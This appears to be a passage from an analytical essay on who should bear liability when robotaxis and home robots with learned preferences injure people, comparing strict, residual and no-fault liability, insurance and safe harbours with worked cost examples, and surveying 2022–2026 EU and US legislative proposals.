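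Injured people get nothing from the company under this rule, but Shavell argues that they can insure themselves, which compensates them more cheaply than lawsuits do. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) object in *Liability for robots II* that victims who receive no money have no reason to sue, so the rule may go unenforced. To detect crashes, Shavell would rely on electronic records from the cars and compulsory reporting, since the people involved could save money by hiding a crash.

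Shavell's rule would add little in the two running cases. The pedestrian and the toddler suffer all the physical harm, so ordinary strict liability already makes the manufacturer bear the whole loss. Shavell accepts that strict liability may work tolerably well when only victims are harmed, provided careless victims can lose compensation. He also doubts that his rule suits accidents that people can easily conceal, and a scald in a private kitchen is easy to conceal.

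### When the owner's care matters

Now suppose the home robot's owner can fit lids to the mugs when children visit. This takes effort worth $3 a year and cuts the remaining risk by a quarter. The table shows the total cost of precautions and injuries per robot.

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No lids | $100 | $40 + $20 = $60 |
| Lids | $3 + $75 = $78 | $40 + $3 + $15 = $58 |

The best result needs both precautions. If the manufacturer always pays for everything, the owner has no financial reason to use lids, and the total stays at $60.

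Guerra and colleagues propose *manufacturer residual liability* for robots that people operate. A careless operator or victim pays for the accident. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. In this example, the owner would face $20 of expected liability without lids, so spending $3 on them makes sense. The manufacturer then expects to pay for accidents that happen with lids on. It compares $75 with $55 and buys the test.

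The manufacturer could also charge for use. With lids and the test, expected liability is $15 a year, or about 0.7 cents for each of the 2,190 hot deliveries. A fee of that size would make owners take account of the risk of each delivery. Safer robots would have lower fees, and Guerra and colleagues expect this difference to drive dangerous robots out of the market.

The model's weakness is its assumption that owners respond to the threat of liability. If some owners never fit lids, they pay for their own accidents and the manufacturer pays nothing for those robots. Once more than a third of owners never fit lids, the manufacturer saves money by skipping the test. A careless owner may also be unable to pay an injured toddler $1 million.

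A modified rule would fix the incentive by having the manufacturer pay the toddler in full and recover from a careless owner only the quarter of the loss that a lid would have prevented. With the test, the owner would face $5 of expected liability and still choose the $3 lids. The manufacturer would face $75 without the test and $55 with it, regardless of how many owners were careless. Courts could apply only a rough version, since nobody knows such percentages precisely.

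Residual liability also gives manufacturers an incentive to record evidence of their customers' carelessness. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage, but in a home that evidence comes from cameras pointed at the family. Their analysis excludes robots with no human operator, so it applies better to home robots than to robotaxis.

### Funds, compulsory insurance and safe harbours

A no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, American law professors, have proposed a manufacturer-funded version for accidents involving highly automated vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares such a change with workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits over workplace injuries. Few people seriously want to abandon workers' compensation.

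A fund can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to take care. Suppose a company with a tenth of the market could spend $40 on a test that saves $80. If every manufacturer pays the same levy per robot, the company gets back only $8 of that saving, so it skips the test. The fund can avoid this by charging each company according to its own record. That works for robotaxis, but it is harder for a small maker of home robots, which might have no serious injuries for years and then one very expensive claim.

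Compulsory insurance also gets money to victims quickly. According to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), the bill behind Britain's 2018 law kept automated cars within ordinary motor insurance for that reason. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The objection is that the owner pays the premium while the manufacturer controls most of the risk. But if insurers could see the test results, they could charge $20 a year for a tested robot and $100 for an untested one, before adding their own costs. Buyers would then save $80 a year by choosing the tested model.

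A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, such as holding a certificate. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a similar proposal to limit manufacturers' liability if they adopt reasonable risk controls. Supporters value the certainty that safe harbours give companies that might otherwise never enter the market.

If a certificate shields the company from damages, the company has no reason to do more than the certificate requires. It will buy the $40 test if that is required, but it will skip another $5 check that would halve the remaining $20 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would have bought both. A certifier who examines the robot before it has interacted with its owner may also not know what to require. Defenders of the protection can partly answer these objections by proposing to cap damages instead of abolishing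 them, and to end the protection when the preference model changes or near misses reveal a new danger.

| Rule | Safety effort | Compensation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence compared with a careful person | Good for errors that such a person would avoid | None if the machine drove as well as that person | Familiar to courts; cheap for ordinary crashes |
| Strict manufacturer liability | Good, even for precautions that courts cannot see | Full, if the company can pay | Raises prices; punitive damages may deter entry |
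| Damages paid to the state | Best for collisions between automated cars | Only from the victim's own insurance | Adds to the cost of every trip |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Good if owners respond to it | Poor if a careless owner has no money | Rewards safer designs and more surveillance |
| No-fault fund | Weak unless each company's levy follows its record | Fast, often limited | Predictable costs |
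| Compulsory insurance | Depends on how well premiums reflect risk | Fast, up to the policy limit | Difficult for new products without claims data |
| Safe harbour | Whatever the certificate requires | Weak without a separate fund | Most certainty for certified products |

For preference errors, strict manufacturer liability is the best starting point, because the useful precautions are often ones a court would never think to ask about. Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to pay claims. The careful-person test could handle ordinary traffic claims while legislatures decide whether to adopt these rules.

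### How far better specification would help

A manufacturer could also reduce disputes by specifying more exactly what the robot should do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes three gaps that open when a machine takes over decisions from people. A better specification of preferences would narrow all three, but by different amounts.

The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. The robotaxi's makers intended it to drive considerately, but the only specification of "considerately" was a set of choices between clips. Better specification addresses this gap directly. Burton and colleagues suggest using reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two agree. A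 panel with nothing to gain from the answer might approve the short wait in the clip, then notice that this conflicts with the principle that a pedestrian's safety outweighs a few seconds' delay. The panel would change its judgement, and the scene would become a reference case for testing.

Some of the gap would remain, because nobody can list every situation on a street or in a home. Burton and colleagues also warn that learning only shifts the difficulty, since the developer still has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention.

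The *responsibility gap* arises when nobody controlled or understood a machine's decision well enough to deserve moral blame. A written minimum wait, approved by a named engineer, would narrow this gap considerably. It would help less with the home robot, which learned its habit after the design was finished, from thanks its owner gave for a different reason.

The *liability gap* is the risk that the injured person bears the loss. Under English law, an agency whose employee negligently scalds a child has to pay even if the agency did nothing wrong. If the agency sends a robot and it scalds the child, the agency may not have to pay, because a robot is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong. Burton and colleagues point out that this rewards companies for replacing staff with machines even when the machines are more dangerous. They propose that the law treat the robot as a person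 solely to make its user liable, so that the choice between worker and machine depends on safety and cost.

Better specification does little to close this gap. It may help the child prove that the robot departed from its specification, but if the robot followed a poor specification exactly, the manufacturer could cite that in its defence. Only a change in the law, or insurance that pays regardless, would close the gap reliably.

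### Insuring a whole fleet

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a shared preference model can cause many robots to fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers one million home robots, and each injury costs $1 million. In the first case, each robot has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury during the year. In the second, the year's update has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a bad preference, which would give every robot a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone. The insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year, and investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk.

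| | Separate errors | One bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries a year | 100 | 100 |
| Injuries in a bad year | About 130 | 10,000 |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital per robot | $1.50 | $495 |
| Premium per robot, before expenses | $101.50 | $595 |

Average harm is the same, but the cover costs nearly six times as much. Many insurers would refuse to offer it or set a low limit.

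Autonomous vehicles in a fleet have already failed together. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a group of robotaxis that became stranded after a concert on a different street reportedly overloaded the mobile phone network. Personalisation offers less protection against shared failures than it seems to, because an update to the shared learning process can change how every robot interprets what it has learned, even if households have taught their robots different habits.

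Insurers also have little evidence of how often updates are dangerous, because each update counts as one trial however many miles the fleet drives. If a company has released 12 updates and none was dangerous, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one will be is still 22%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 updates, none of them dangerous. The insurer therefore has to base the premium on the company's testing and release procedures as well as its record.

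A two-week trial on 5% of the fleet, like the one in the robotaxi's change plan, would also protect the insurer. At the rate in the example, a bad update would cause about 19 injuries during the trial, compared with about 380 if every robot ran it for two weeks. An insurer could require such a trial, and a tested way to restore the old model, as conditions of cover. The policy should also state whether 19 injuries from one update count as one event or 19, because that determines how many times the deductible and the limit apply.

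Insurers have begun to price automated driving. The study of Waymo's injury claims was a joint project with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about half for Tesla owners while Full Self-Driving is on. Both are based on average driving, and neither shows what an insurer would charge to cover a rare error across a fleet. California requires companies that run driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. In the example, that would cover five injuries, which is enough for most single crashes but not for a bad update.

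Home robots have no comparable claims history. Ordinary home insurance often covers an owner who is liable for a guest's injury, but the insurer has no data for adjusting the premium to how a robot behaves. Manufacturers may find it harder to get cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to businesses' general liability policies. Such an exclusion could apply to a robot that uses a language model to turn its owner's habits into written preferences, so the maker should find out whether its policy covers the robot before selling any.

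### Proposals in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so that October.

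The new product liability rules give similar help against manufacturers, so the withdrawal matters most for claims against anyone else. A pedestrian who sues a robotaxi operator for carelessness, or a family that sues a care agency, still depends on national rules of proof.

American proposals point in several directions.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis, June 2025 | Protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems, if they publish specified information about them | Introduced |
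| AI LEAD Act, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, September 2025 | Treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings | Introduced |
| Senate duty-of-care draft, September 2026 | Require AI companies to take reasonable steps against major harms, and override state AI laws | Under negotiation |
| Hawley and Murphy bill, October 2026 | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents | Introduced |

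None of these appears to have become law, and any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Law360 also reported that a House Democrat had circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The AI LEAD Act is the most relevant to learned preferences. A home robot is already a product under state law, so the Act would probably help most against a separate company that supplied only the preference model. The Hawley and Murphy bill, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, would cover neither the scald nor the collision. Hawley wants new AI regulation, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

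The duty-of-care draft could matter more because it might remove injury claims under state law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. American injury claims rest mostly on state law, so Congress should say explicitly that those claims survive. Otherwise a manufacturer could argue that a federal duty aimed at catastrophes had displaced the scalded child's ordinary claim.
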